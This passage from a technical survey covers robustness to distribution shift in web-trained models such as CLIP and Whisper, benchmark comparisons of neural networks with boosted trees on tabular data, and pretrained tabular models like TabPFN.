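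Recht and colleagues' fitted line predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 64.4% for a network with 76.2% on ImageNet. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on that line. CLIP is 5.7 points above it, which is its effective robustness on this test. Training on more data had previously gained about one point at best. The gap on ImageNet-A is less informative, because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network whose mistakes were used to choose the test images.

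The researchers then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Of the seven, only ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, showed a clear gain. In its post, OpenAI compares conventional networks to students who prepare for an exam by studying only past exams. The researchers are more cautious in the paper and leave open why the gain did not carry over.

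CLIP read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI attributes this to a lack of similar pictures in the training data. CLIP also did only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

### Why CLIP is robust

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so comparing it with ResNet-101 cannot show which difference mattered. Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes separately: the number of training pictures, the choice of pictures, the use of text in training, the use of text at test time, and the contrastive loss. Taori and colleagues' experiments with smaller versions of ImageNet had already indicated that the number of pictures was an unlikely cause.

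To test how training on text affects robustness, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's approach, and another on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. The network trained on text was no more robust than the one trained on labels. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

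They also tried the reverse, keeping web pictures and removing most of the language. They first trained a network to learn features from 14.8 million Flickr pictures in the YFCC collection without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP network trained on the same collection with full captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet.

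The other two candidates also failed to explain the robustness. In more than a hundred experiments with different wordings of the class descriptions, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses produced the same trade-off. Contrastive training on ImageNet's pictures alone gave little or no effective robustness. The remaining candidate is the choice of pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that web-trained CLIP networks are robust, while those trained on ImageNet's pictures and captions typically lose more than half of their accuracy on shifted tests.

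Fang and colleagues conclude that the greater diversity of web pictures is the main cause of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift. This is plausible, but their experiments swapped whole datasets and did not vary diversity alone. The networks they trained on YFCC were also far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. Language still matters indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied pictures that nobody has labelled.

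### From audiobooks to ordinary speech

Speech recognition had a similar gap between benchmark results and performance elsewhere. Its main benchmark, LibriSpeech, consists of audiobook recordings. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In 2015, the network Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean test, slightly lower than the 5.8% its developers reported for people. By 2021 the best result was 1.4%. Yet on other recordings, networks trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a human transcriber.

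Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, argue that the comparison between speech recognition networks and people was misleading. The network has trained on many hours of recordings from the same source as the test, while the person has not practised on that dataset. Only the person's score therefore measures how well a listener handles new material.

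The speech recognition network Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the web and tested without any training on the benchmarks' own data. The table compares it with wav2vec 2.0, which has the same error rate as Whisper on LibriSpeech's clean test.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Volunteers reading sentences (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
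| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 tests other than LibriSpeech clean | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Before scoring, the researchers applied rules to remove harmless differences such as spacing and spelling. They developed the rules by looking at cases where such differences penalised Whisper, so the rules may favour it somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap of this size.

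Whisper's developers also added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 networks trained on LibriSpeech. With very little noise, many of those networks beat Whisper. With added pub chatter, all 14 did worse than Whisper when the speech had less than ten times the power of the noise.

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 differ in size and design as well as data, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the controlled experiments on CLIP. However, Radford and colleagues did train one design on different amounts of data. Its average error rate in English was 30.5% with 3,405 hours of data, 14.4% with 13,621 hours, and 10.9% with 54,486 hours. The full dataset was more than twelve times larger still, but lowered the error rate only to 9.9%. In other languages, the error rate fell by about half for every sixteenfold increase in data.

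In 2022, Whisper was close to professional level on fairly ordinary recordings. On 25 English recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, four human transcription services were only a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper, and a service that combined people with software was 1.15 points better. Whisper still made errors on more than a third of the words when the microphone was far from the speakers.

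*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) still treats Whisper as the most prominent example of training on imperfect transcripts. Whisper's 2022 error rates are only a tentative guide to speech recognition in 2026, since newer systems may do better. But they show that a good score on clean, read speech is a poor predictor of accuracy on a meeting recorded from across the room.

### Test conditions in the training data

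One objection to these results is that a web-trained network may have seen the test conditions before. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they are common on the web. A web-trained network's high score on sketches may therefore reflect familiarity with sketches instead of an ability to handle new kinds of pictures.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the question in their paper's title, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, an open collection of web pictures and captions. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained those of 0.04%. A CLIP network trained on LAION pictures correctly classified 69% of the sketches with duplicates in the training data, but only 35% of those without close matches.

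This correlation does not prove that the similar pictures caused the high scores, because common kinds of sketch may also be easier. The researchers therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. For each test picture, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet picture was. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a husky had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION picture with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6. The remaining data was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was.

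Accuracy fell on some tests, but only slightly overall, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's robustness. The experiment does not rule out that CLIP benefits from broader familiarity with the types of images in the tests. For example, sketches of other objects, or in other styles, could remain in the training data and still help the network recognize sketched objects. The team also measured similarity with CLIP's own features, which may miss resemblances that matter.

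*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to ImageNet-C, the benchmark of artificially damaged pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION's data, so ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar damage for a network trained on such data.

Li and colleagues' replacement uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web, each at five levels of intensity. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical strips. The task is to sort the objects into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test. They tested 58 networks and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

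The networks' scores varied much more than on older benchmarks, and the new pictures were farther from LAION's data than ImageNet-C's pictures were (about 70 against 40 on a standard measure). Lower scores alone would not prove that the distortions are unfamiliar, since cutting up a picture also destroys information. But the best networks matched or beat the best human participants, so they must have learned something that carries over to new kinds of distortion, unless web data contains more mosaics and bent strips than the researchers believe.

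The objection also matters less to users than to researchers. If a factory expects blurred pictures, a network trained on millions of them is useful whether or not its success counts as generalisation. The objection does matter when nobody can predict what will go wrong.

### How much filtering helps

The other objection is that "unfiltered" data has usually had some filtering, and that more filtering helps. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP itself to select its pairs. Whisper's developers removed transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, for instance because they had no commas or were entirely in capitals. They also checked that the audio and transcript were in the same language, and looked for bad sources by hand. They thought that varied audio helps a network but that varied transcript quality does not.

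The remaining errors were harmful when they followed a pattern. Many transcripts included the speaker's name, so early versions of Whisper predicted speakers' names, which could rarely be inferred from the audio. The developers corrected this by briefly training the models on transcripts without names. They had also collected 9,000 hours of supposedly Welsh speech with English translations, but most of it was English speech that a program had mislabeled as Welsh. Whisper translated Welsh badly, even though it nominally had more translation data for Welsh than for French or Spanish.

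Fang and colleagues' results show directly how much loose captions lower accuracy in image classification. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. When the team replaced the text with the correct class name in a simple template such as "a photo of a dog", accuracy was 50.5%. The loose captions thus lowered accuracy by 19 points on the same pictures, although they made no difference to effective robustness. Part of the gap arises because ImageNet accuracy measures only whether a network identifies the class, which the template states, and not anything else the network might learn from a caption.

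*DataComp* (2023) turned filtering into a contest. Participants choose training data from 12.8 billion pairs of pictures and text or bring in their own, and the organisers train a CLIP network on it with a fixed program. A network trained on the organisers' best selection, DataComp-1B, reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points better than OpenAI's CLIP network with the same design, training procedure and amount of computation. The two datasets differ in their sources as well as their filters, so the gain is not due to filtering alone.

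A later method uses curated data to choose which web data to keep. *HyperCLIP* (2024) describes data filtering networks, which are CLIP networks that score image-caption pairs from the web. Developers trained the one it uses on 357 million human-verified pairs, then fine-tuned it on datasets including ImageNet. *HyperCLIP* also keeps only captions that contain the name of an ImageNet category. Such filters remove errors, but they also make the training data more like the benchmark, so part of any gain on ImageNet may not carry over to other tasks.

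The best amount of filtering depends on how much data is available. When Fang and colleagues removed non-English captions from their small dataset, accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5% because they lost a fifth of the pictures. With LAION's much larger collection, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found 100 million pictures that trained CLIP about as well as 200 million. But they chose the pictures most similar to six ImageNet-based tests, which a developer who does not know the future task could not do.

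Adding another source of training data does not always make a network more robust. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compares CLIP networks trained on different web sources, including Wikipedia. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' summary of the result, a network trained on a mixture of sources falls between the networks trained on each source alone in robustness.

### Edits and corruptions in 2026

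Training on web data has reduced, but not eliminated, the accuracy that models lose when pictures are edited in common ways. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine edits to the test pictures, each at a range of strengths meant to be realistic. They tested a zero-shot CLIP classifier and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions. The table gives each model's accuracy on unedited pictures and its average loss, in percentage points, for six of the edits.

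| Edit | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food-101 | DINOv2, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Random noise | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.4 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 |
| Out-of-focus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Blur as through frosted glass | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |

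DINOv2 lost less accuracy in most cases, but its classifier had been trained on labelled pictures, unlike CLIP's, so the table cannot show which way of learning features is better. Edits generally changed the features of larger CLIP networks more than those of smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 network was steadier than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues also trained CLIP to give a picture and its compressed copy similar features, which made the features steadier and left accuracy on unedited pictures almost unchanged.

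Stronger damage is still a serious problem for smaller networks. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a medium-sized CLIP network scored 66.7% on ImageNet, 57.2% on average across four natural shifts and only 25.5% on ImageNet-C. Web data contains plenty of blur and noise, so training on such pictures is evidently not enough to make a network robust to them, which limits the overlap objection. Li and colleagues found much higher scores on ImageNet-C, but many of their networks were larger or were trained further on ImageNet, and the networks had to choose among only 16 classes.

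Huang and colleagues also compared more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a network or its answers using the unlabelled pictures it is given in use. One method makes many crops of a picture and changes the wording vectors until CLIP's answers become more confident. The highest accuracy was 63.0% on natural shifts and 30.9% on ImageNet-C, achieved by different methods. Two methods reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C to below 5%.

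Artificial damage can still help developers find weaknesses before a network goes into use. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on 1,000 pictures, on artificially damaged copies, and on photographs of the pictures shown on screens and in print. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures it had named correctly by the probability it assigned to the right answer on the damaged copies. The 20% with the lowest probabilities included 67% of the pictures that failed under mild screen conditions and 45% of those that failed under mild print conditions. Ranking by confidence on the undamaged pictures found 58% and 36%. A developer with time to photograph only a fifth of the pictures would therefore find more failures by using artificial damage to choose them, but would still miss many.

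## From 2021: neural networks against decision trees on tables

The web has hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but nothing comparable for one bank's loans or one shop's orders. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 tabular datasets that researchers commonly use, and most had fewer than 100,000 rows and fewer than 60 columns. Some columns are unrelated to the outcome, and tables have no neighbouring pixels for convolution to exploit. Boosted trees continued to outperform neural networks on such data long after networks had become the standard method for image recognition.

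### A four-row example

Suppose a bank wants to predict repayment from four past loans.

| Age | Income | Housing | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | \$30,000 | rents | no |
| 52 | \$35,000 | owns | no |
| 45 | \$40,000 | lives with family | yes |
| 31 | \$90,000 | rents | yes |

A program that builds a decision tree tries every possible cut in every column. The best cut by age and the best cut by housing each get one borrower wrong. A cut at an income of \$37,500 gets all four right, so the program chooses it. Only the order of the incomes matters, so the cut would stay where it is even if the last borrower earned \$9 million.

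For a network, the usual preparation replaces housing with three yes-or-no columns and rescales age and income. The first borrower becomes (−1.26, −0.78, 1, 0, 0), and each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all five numbers. The incomes of \$35,000 and \$40,000, on either side of the tree's cut, are 0.21 apart after rescaling. If the last borrower earned \$9 million, those two incomes would be 0.0013 apart, and the network would need a very large weight to separate them.

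Four rows are too few for either method, because a column of random numbers would separate these two groups perfectly one time in three. With ten borrowers in each group, that chance falls to about one in 92,000, but partial separation by chance is still common, and every useless column adds more of it.

### New networks on unfamiliar datasets

By 2021 several papers had introduced neural networks for tables and reported that these networks beat boosted trees. In *Tabular Data*, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Amitai Armon tested four of them against XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. Three of the networks, TabNet, DNF-Net and NODE, came from papers, and the fourth, a convolutional network, came from a data-science competition. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon used three datasets from each of the three papers and added two others. They tuned all the models the same way, searching for good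 settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, for 1,000 steps per dataset.

TabNet, DNF-Net and NODE beat XGBoost in six of nine comparisons on datasets from each model's own paper, but in only four of 24 on other datasets. Some of those four wins were smaller than the random variation between runs. The table shows how far each model fell short of the best result on average, counting only datasets that its own paper had not used.

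| Model | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| XGBoost and the four networks combined | 2.3% |
| XGBoost | 3.3% |
| Convolutional network | 7.6% |
| TabNet | 10.5% |
| DNF-Net | 12.0% |
| NODE | 14.2% |

The networks matched their published results on their own datasets, so faulty reimplementation does not explain the pattern. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggest that researchers had picked datasets that suited their models, or had tuned the models more thoroughly on those datasets. Still, combining the networks with XGBoost worked better than combining XGBoost with two non-neural methods, probably because networks and trees make different mistakes.

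Eleven datasets were too few to settle the question, and some were faulty. XGBoost beat all four networks on five datasets, with its largest leads on Eye Movements and Gesture Phase. Rubachev and colleagues later listed both as having leaks, such as near-copies of test rows in the training data. A leak doesn't necessarily favour trees, but it makes those two results hard to interpret.

### Forty-five datasets and 400 settings

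Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, assembled a larger benchmark with written rules for inclusion. Each of its 45 datasets had at least 3,000 rows and four columns, and the columns had to measure different kinds of things. They left out time series, games such as poker where the columns fully determine the answer, and datasets on which a simple model did almost as well as a complex one. They capped training sets at 10,000 rows.

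They compared three tree methods (random forests and two versions of boosting) with four networks (a plain dense network, a ResNet, and two transformers called FT-Transformer and SAINT). For each model and dataset, they tried about 400 random combinations of settings, starting with the defaults. They then computed the test score a developer could expect after trying any given number of combinations and keeping the one that did best on validation data. They averaged this score over 15 random orderings of the search to reduce the effect of luck. This protocol addresses the common objection that networks lose only because nobody has tuned them enough.

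Trees outperformed networks at every search budget, and the gap was still wide after hundreds of trials. Trees also trained faster. Most of the gap remained on tables with only numerical columns, so categorical columns were not the main problem for networks.

The size of the gap is harder to judge, because the scores are normalised. On each classification dataset, the best model gets 1 and a model near the bottom gets 0. If those two models have accuracies of 90% and 80%, a model with 88% scores 0.8. If they have 90% and 89%, a model with 89.8% also scores 0.8, although hardly any user would notice a gap that small.

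Grinsztajn and colleagues also removed every missing value, balanced the classes and dropped columns with more than 20 categories. They did this to isolate what is specific to tables, but it means the trees won on tables that were cleaner than most. Missing values and rare classes therefore cannot explain the trees' lead.

### Smoothing, useless columns and rotation

To find the explanation, the researchers changed the numerical classification datasets in ways that should affect one type of model more than the other.

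The first experiment smoothed the training labels by replacing each row's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows, which erases abrupt changes. Light smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks. The trees had therefore used irregular patterns that the networks had not learned. Such patterns are plausible in tables, since a bank may refuse everyone below a fixed income or a tax may start at a fixed price. A tree can represent a jump with one split, while networks tend to learn gradual changes first.

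The second experiment tested the effect of useless columns. The researchers ranked each dataset's columns by their importance to a random forest and removed the least important ones. Boosted trees lost little accuracy even without half of the columns, and a model trained only on the removed half did poorly, so most of those columns carried little information. Removing them narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the other models, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. Useless columns hurt the FT-Transformer less than the ResNet.

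The third experiment rotated the data. A rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of them. With two rescaled columns, for example, a turn of 45 degrees gives

$$z_1 = \frac{\text{age} + \text{income}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\text{income} - \text{age}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

This loses no information, because anyone can calculate age and income from $z_1$ and $z_2$. But a cut at a fixed income is now a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of many small cuts. After random rotations, the ResNet's accuracy stayed the same and every other model's fell. The ranking reversed, with networks above trees and the ResNet above the FT-Transformer.

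The trees' advantage thus depends on columns that mean something on their own, such as age and income. The FT-Transformer falls in between because it first processes each column separately, which also helps explain why useless columns hurt it less.

### The cost of rotation invariance

The ResNet's indifference to rotation may look like a strength, but it is costly when most columns are useless. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning method rotationally invariant if

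$$L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)$$

for every training set $S$, test row $x$ and rotation $M$. Here $L[S](x)$ is the method's prediction for $x$ after training on $S$, and $MS$ is the training set with every row rotated. For methods that involve chance, the two predictions need only have the same probabilities.

An ordinary dense network meets this definition if its random starting weights favour no direction. A first-layer unit with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot x$. If the data are rotated by $M$, a unit with weights $Mw$ computes the same number, since $(Mw)\cdot(Mx) = w \cdot x$, and the starting weights were as likely to be $Mw$ as $w$. Decision trees that split on one column at a time do not meet the definition.

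Ng proved that for every rotationally invariant method there is an easy-looking problem that it learns slowly. The label is 1 if the first column is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and the other columns are irrelevant. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$ reliably with $n$ columns, the method needs a number of training examples

$$m = \Omega(n/\varepsilon),$$

which means at least proportional to $n/\varepsilon$. Methods that are good at selecting columns need a number proportional only to $\log n$. Going from 100 columns to 1,000 therefore multiplies the first requirement by ten and the second by 1.5.

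The reason is easiest to see in a table with 100 rows and 1,000 columns. The rows span at most 100 directions of a 1,000-dimensional space. Rotating the other 900 directions doesn't change the training data, so a rotationally invariant method cannot favor the relevant column over the countless mixtures of columns in that space. A method that treats columns separately can test them one at a time.

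Ng illustrated this with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 columns, only one of which was relevant. Logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which is not rotationally invariant, kept a low error as columns were added. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights is rotationally invariant, and its error soon approached 50%, no better than guessing.

The theorem is about the worst case, and networks would do better if the outcome depended a little on every column. But the experiments by Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that real tables are often close enough to the worst case for the theorem to matter. They also suggest that processing each column separately before mixing it with the others would help.

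### How much the choice matters

McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, questioned how much the debate matters. They compared 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets, with up to 30 settings for each algorithm. On the 98 datasets that nearly all the algorithms could handle, CatBoost had the best average rank, 5.5, followed by TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Of the other boosted-tree programs, XGBoost averaged 6.9 and LightGBM 8.5, which put LightGBM behind the ResNet at 7.7. Nearly every algorithm was the best on at least one dataset and the worst on another.

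The researchers then compared testing 30 settings of CatBoost with trying both families at their default settings and keeping the better one. Tuning CatBoost gained more on about a third of the datasets, which is useful to know for a developer with little time. On the other two-thirds, the choice of family mattered at least as much.

The result is compatible with the trees' clear win in the earlier benchmark, because the two studies chose their datasets differently. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded easy and small tables. McElfresh and colleagues used 98 datasets, 57 of which had no more than 1,250 rows. With 1,250 test predictions, the standard error of an accuracy of 85% is about one percentage point, so a real difference can go undetected. When McElfresh and colleagues selected the 36 hardest datasets, boosted trees came first on 23, even though the team had deliberately added some on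 which trees did badly.

They also looked for dataset properties that predict the winner. Trees did relatively better on larger datasets and on irregular ones, whose columns are skewed or contain extreme values. The result for irregular datasets fits the four-row example, where one huge income squeezed the others together. The result for larger datasets may be partly due to the two-hour limit on each training run, which could penalise slow networks on big tables.

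### Better ordinary networks

Two networks from 2024 addressed these weaknesses without an exotic design. The first, RealMLP, is a dense network with three hidden layers and a long list of small improvements. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, began with the way numbers enter the network. They subtract a column's median from each value, divide by the width of the middle half of the column, and pass the result $x$ through

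$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1 + (x/3)^2}},$$

which keeps it between −3 and 3. If the median income is \$40,000 and half of all incomes lie between \$30,000 and \$50,000, then \$60,000 becomes 0.95 and \$9 million becomes almost exactly 3. The very rich borrower no longer affects the spacing of everyone else.

Next, the network turns each number into a short vector, or embedding, using cosine waves of several frequencies, which makes abrupt changes easier to learn. It also multiplies each column by its own adjustable factor, so that training can reduce the influence of a useless column. Both steps treat columns separately and so break rotation invariance. However, the researchers found that changes to training and other details outside the architecture mattered at least as much as the architecture itself, so the three experiments explain only part of the earlier gap.

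Holzmüller and colleagues chose RealMLP's default settings on 118 datasets and tested them on 90 others. With these defaults, RealMLP had a lower average classification and regression error than boosted trees, but the trees did better when scored by AUC. On the benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues, RealMLP did worse than CatBoost at classification and about equally well at regression. Holzmüller and colleagues therefore recommend trying both neural networks and boosted trees with good defaults, which in their tests took less time than tuning a single model and was often as accurate.

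The second network, TabM, borrows the idea of combining many weak models. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, train 32 networks at once and average their predictions. Separate networks would need 32 sets of weights, so these share most of theirs. In each layer, network $i$ computes

$$l_i(x) = s_i \odot \big(W(r_i \odot x)\big) + b_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. All 32 networks share the large matrix $W$, and each has its own short lists $r_i$, $s_i$ and $b_i$. With 512 units per layer, $W$ has 262,144 weights and each network adds only 1,536 numbers. The whole layer has about 311,000 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for 32 separate networks.

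Sharing weights among TabM's 32 networks saved memory and also improved accuracy, apparently because it limits overfitting. Even the best of the 32 networks was no better alone than an ordinary dense network, but the average of their predictions was much better. On 46 datasets, TabM was the strongest of the deep models tested and competitive with boosted trees.

TabM also had lower error than XGBoost on two very large tables, which complicates the finding that larger tables favour trees. Its error was 1.409 against XGBoost's 1.423 on 13 million rows of weather data, and 0.1583 against 0.1601 on 6.5 million rows of route data. These gains are about 1%, and TabM took one to two hours to train, while XGBoost took 10 to 28 minutes.

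*Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, still considers boosted trees a strong baseline and notes that deep methods' advantages sometimes shrink as researchers test on more datasets. It lists speed, easy handling of mixed columns and robustness to missing values among the strengths of trees. The comparisons above largely don't test robustness to missing values, since both Grinsztajn and colleagues and Holzmüller and colleagues removed rows with missing numbers.

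### Industrial tables split by time

Most of these comparisons also relied on random splits, which make a model look better than it is if the data change over time. Rubachev and colleagues examined 100 academic datasets and found 53 that had no other obvious fault but had been collected over a period in which the data may have drifted. Only 15 datasets came with the timestamps needed for a temporal split, so researchers could not have noticed the problem in most of the tables. Even the benchmark that excluded time series had 22 datasets that needed such a split, and only five of them allowed one.

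The replacement benchmark, TabReD, has eight datasets from industry, four from data-science competitions and four from a large technology company. They have between 98 and 1,026 columns, far more than most academic tables, because engineers had computed many of the columns from the raw records. All eight are split into training and test sets by time.

The table compares XGBoost with three networks: a plain dense network, the same kind of network with embeddings for numerical columns, and TabR, which looks up similar training rows before predicting. The first three tasks use AUC, where higher is better, and the others use error, where lower is better.

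| Task | XGBoost | Plain network | With embeddings | TabR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance plan accepted | 0.9601 | 0.9500 | 0.9621 | 0.9487 |
| Shop offer redeemed | 0.5763 | 0.6015 | 0.5957 | 0.5943 |
| Loan default | 0.8670 | 0.8545 | 0.8568 | 0.8501 |
| House price | 0.2419 | 0.2508 | 0.2438 | 0.2820 |
| Cooking time | 0.4823 | 0.4820 | 0.4812 | 0.4828 |
| Delivery time | 0.5468 | 0.5504 | 0.5527 | 0.5514 |
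| Driving time | 0.1616 | 0.1622 | 0.1616 | 0.1639 |
| Temperature | 1.4671 | 1.5470 | 1.5177 | 1.4666 |
| Average rank among 18 methods | 2.9 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

Many of the differences are tiny. The three boosted-tree programs ranked ahead of every individual network, and only an averaged group of networks with embeddings ranked higher, at 2.4. TabR had beaten boosted trees on academic benchmarks but did worse on average here than the plain network. All four researchers had helped to develop TabR, so favouritism cannot explain its poor result. They suspect that old rows become less useful as conditions change, and that hundreds of noisy or overlapping columns make it harder to find rows that are really similar.

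To isolate the effect of the split, the team made three temporal and three random splits of each dataset, with equal numbers of rows, and compared the same four types of model. The ranking changed with the type of split. XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller with temporal splits on six of the eight datasets, and scores generally varied more between training runs.

One possible reason is that trees exploit information that a random split leaks. Suppose a restaurant is short of cooks one Friday. A random split puts some of that evening's slow orders in the training set and others in the test set, so a model that can identify that evening scores well. Identifying it would not help the model predict the following Friday. If this explanation is right, random splits have exaggerated the trees' lead in older benchmarks too, though nobody can measure by how much in datasets without dates.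 TabReD has no medical, scientific or social data, so the size of the effect in those fields is unknown.

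## From 2022: networks pretrained on synthetic tables

Every network in the previous section started from random weights on each new table. Image networks had long avoided this by pretraining on large photograph collections, which works because all photographs consist of pixels. Tables lack such a shared unit, since the third column of a bank's table is unrelated to the third column of a hospital's. In 2022 Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues introduced TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on artificial tables, which a program can generate in any number. By 2026 its successors and rivals led the standard benchmarks for tables, though not on every kind of data.

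### How TabPFN makes a prediction

Hollmann and Hutter later co-founded Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the program that generates the training tables. The program first chooses the number of rows and columns. It then draws a random causal graph, a set of variables connected by arrows from cause to effect, without loops. Variables without causes get random values, and the program computes every other variable from its causes, using a randomly chosen formula and some noise. For example, A might be random, B might be A squared plus noise, and C might be 1 whenever B exceeds a threshold. Finally, the program picks some variables as columns and one as the outcome, and post-processes the table.

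During training, the transformer receives a table in which some rows keep their outcomes and serve as context, while the outcomes of the other rows are hidden. It predicts the hidden outcomes, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower the loss. The next table comes from a new graph.

After the network has been pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, its weights stay fixed. A bank, for example, can supply its past loans as context and its new applicants as rows with unknown outcomes, and the network predicts those outcomes without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call these pretrained networks tabular foundation models.

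For yes-or-no outcomes, the last step of TabPFN-3 is essentially a weighted average of the outcomes in the context:

$$p = \sum_n \alpha_n y_n.$$

Here $y_n$ is 1 if past borrower $n$ defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights $\alpha_n$ add up to 1. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The network computes the weights from the whole context, so which borrowers count as similar depends on the table.

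### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

Bayesian prediction averages over all the processes that could have produced the data, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write it as

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

where $D$ is the context, $x$ is the new row, $\theta$ is a process that generates tables and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the probability of that process given the context.

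Suppose the generator makes only two kinds of table, equally often. Borrowers default with probability 0.8 in the first kind and 0.2 in the second. The context contains three borrowers; the first two defaulted and the third did not. The first kind of table produces this context with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The first kind is therefore four times as likely, so the two kinds have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 given the context. The Bayesian prediction of the next borrower's probability of default is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

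The network learns to match the result of this calculation through training, without being programmed to perform it. In 68% of the training tables with this context, the next borrower defaults, and the average training loss is lowest when the network's output matches that frequency. With realistic tables, the same context almost never occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones and its answer is approximate.

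The generator therefore determines which patterns the network favors before it receives real data. In most of the artificial tables, the context and the hidden rows came from the same process, which amounts to assuming i.i.d. data. Prior Labs added tables with time trends and distribution shift to TabPFN-3's training data.

### Missing values and outliers

The first TabPFN handled only clean numerical tables. The second version added support for categories, missing values and outliers. A generator can introduce missing values and outliers after creating a table. For example, it might delete a tenth of the cells and multiply a few others by a thousand, but leave the outcomes unchanged. The network then has a lower loss if its predictions rely on the undamaged cells.

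The network can learn only to work around gaps if the deletions in its synthetic training tables are purely random, but it can also learn that a gap may be informative if they depend on the deleted values. For example, a missing construction year for a garage may mean that the house has no garage. TabPFN-3 receives a flag showing whether each cell is blank, much like the mask in GRU-D, so it can use any relation between gaps and outcomes in the context.

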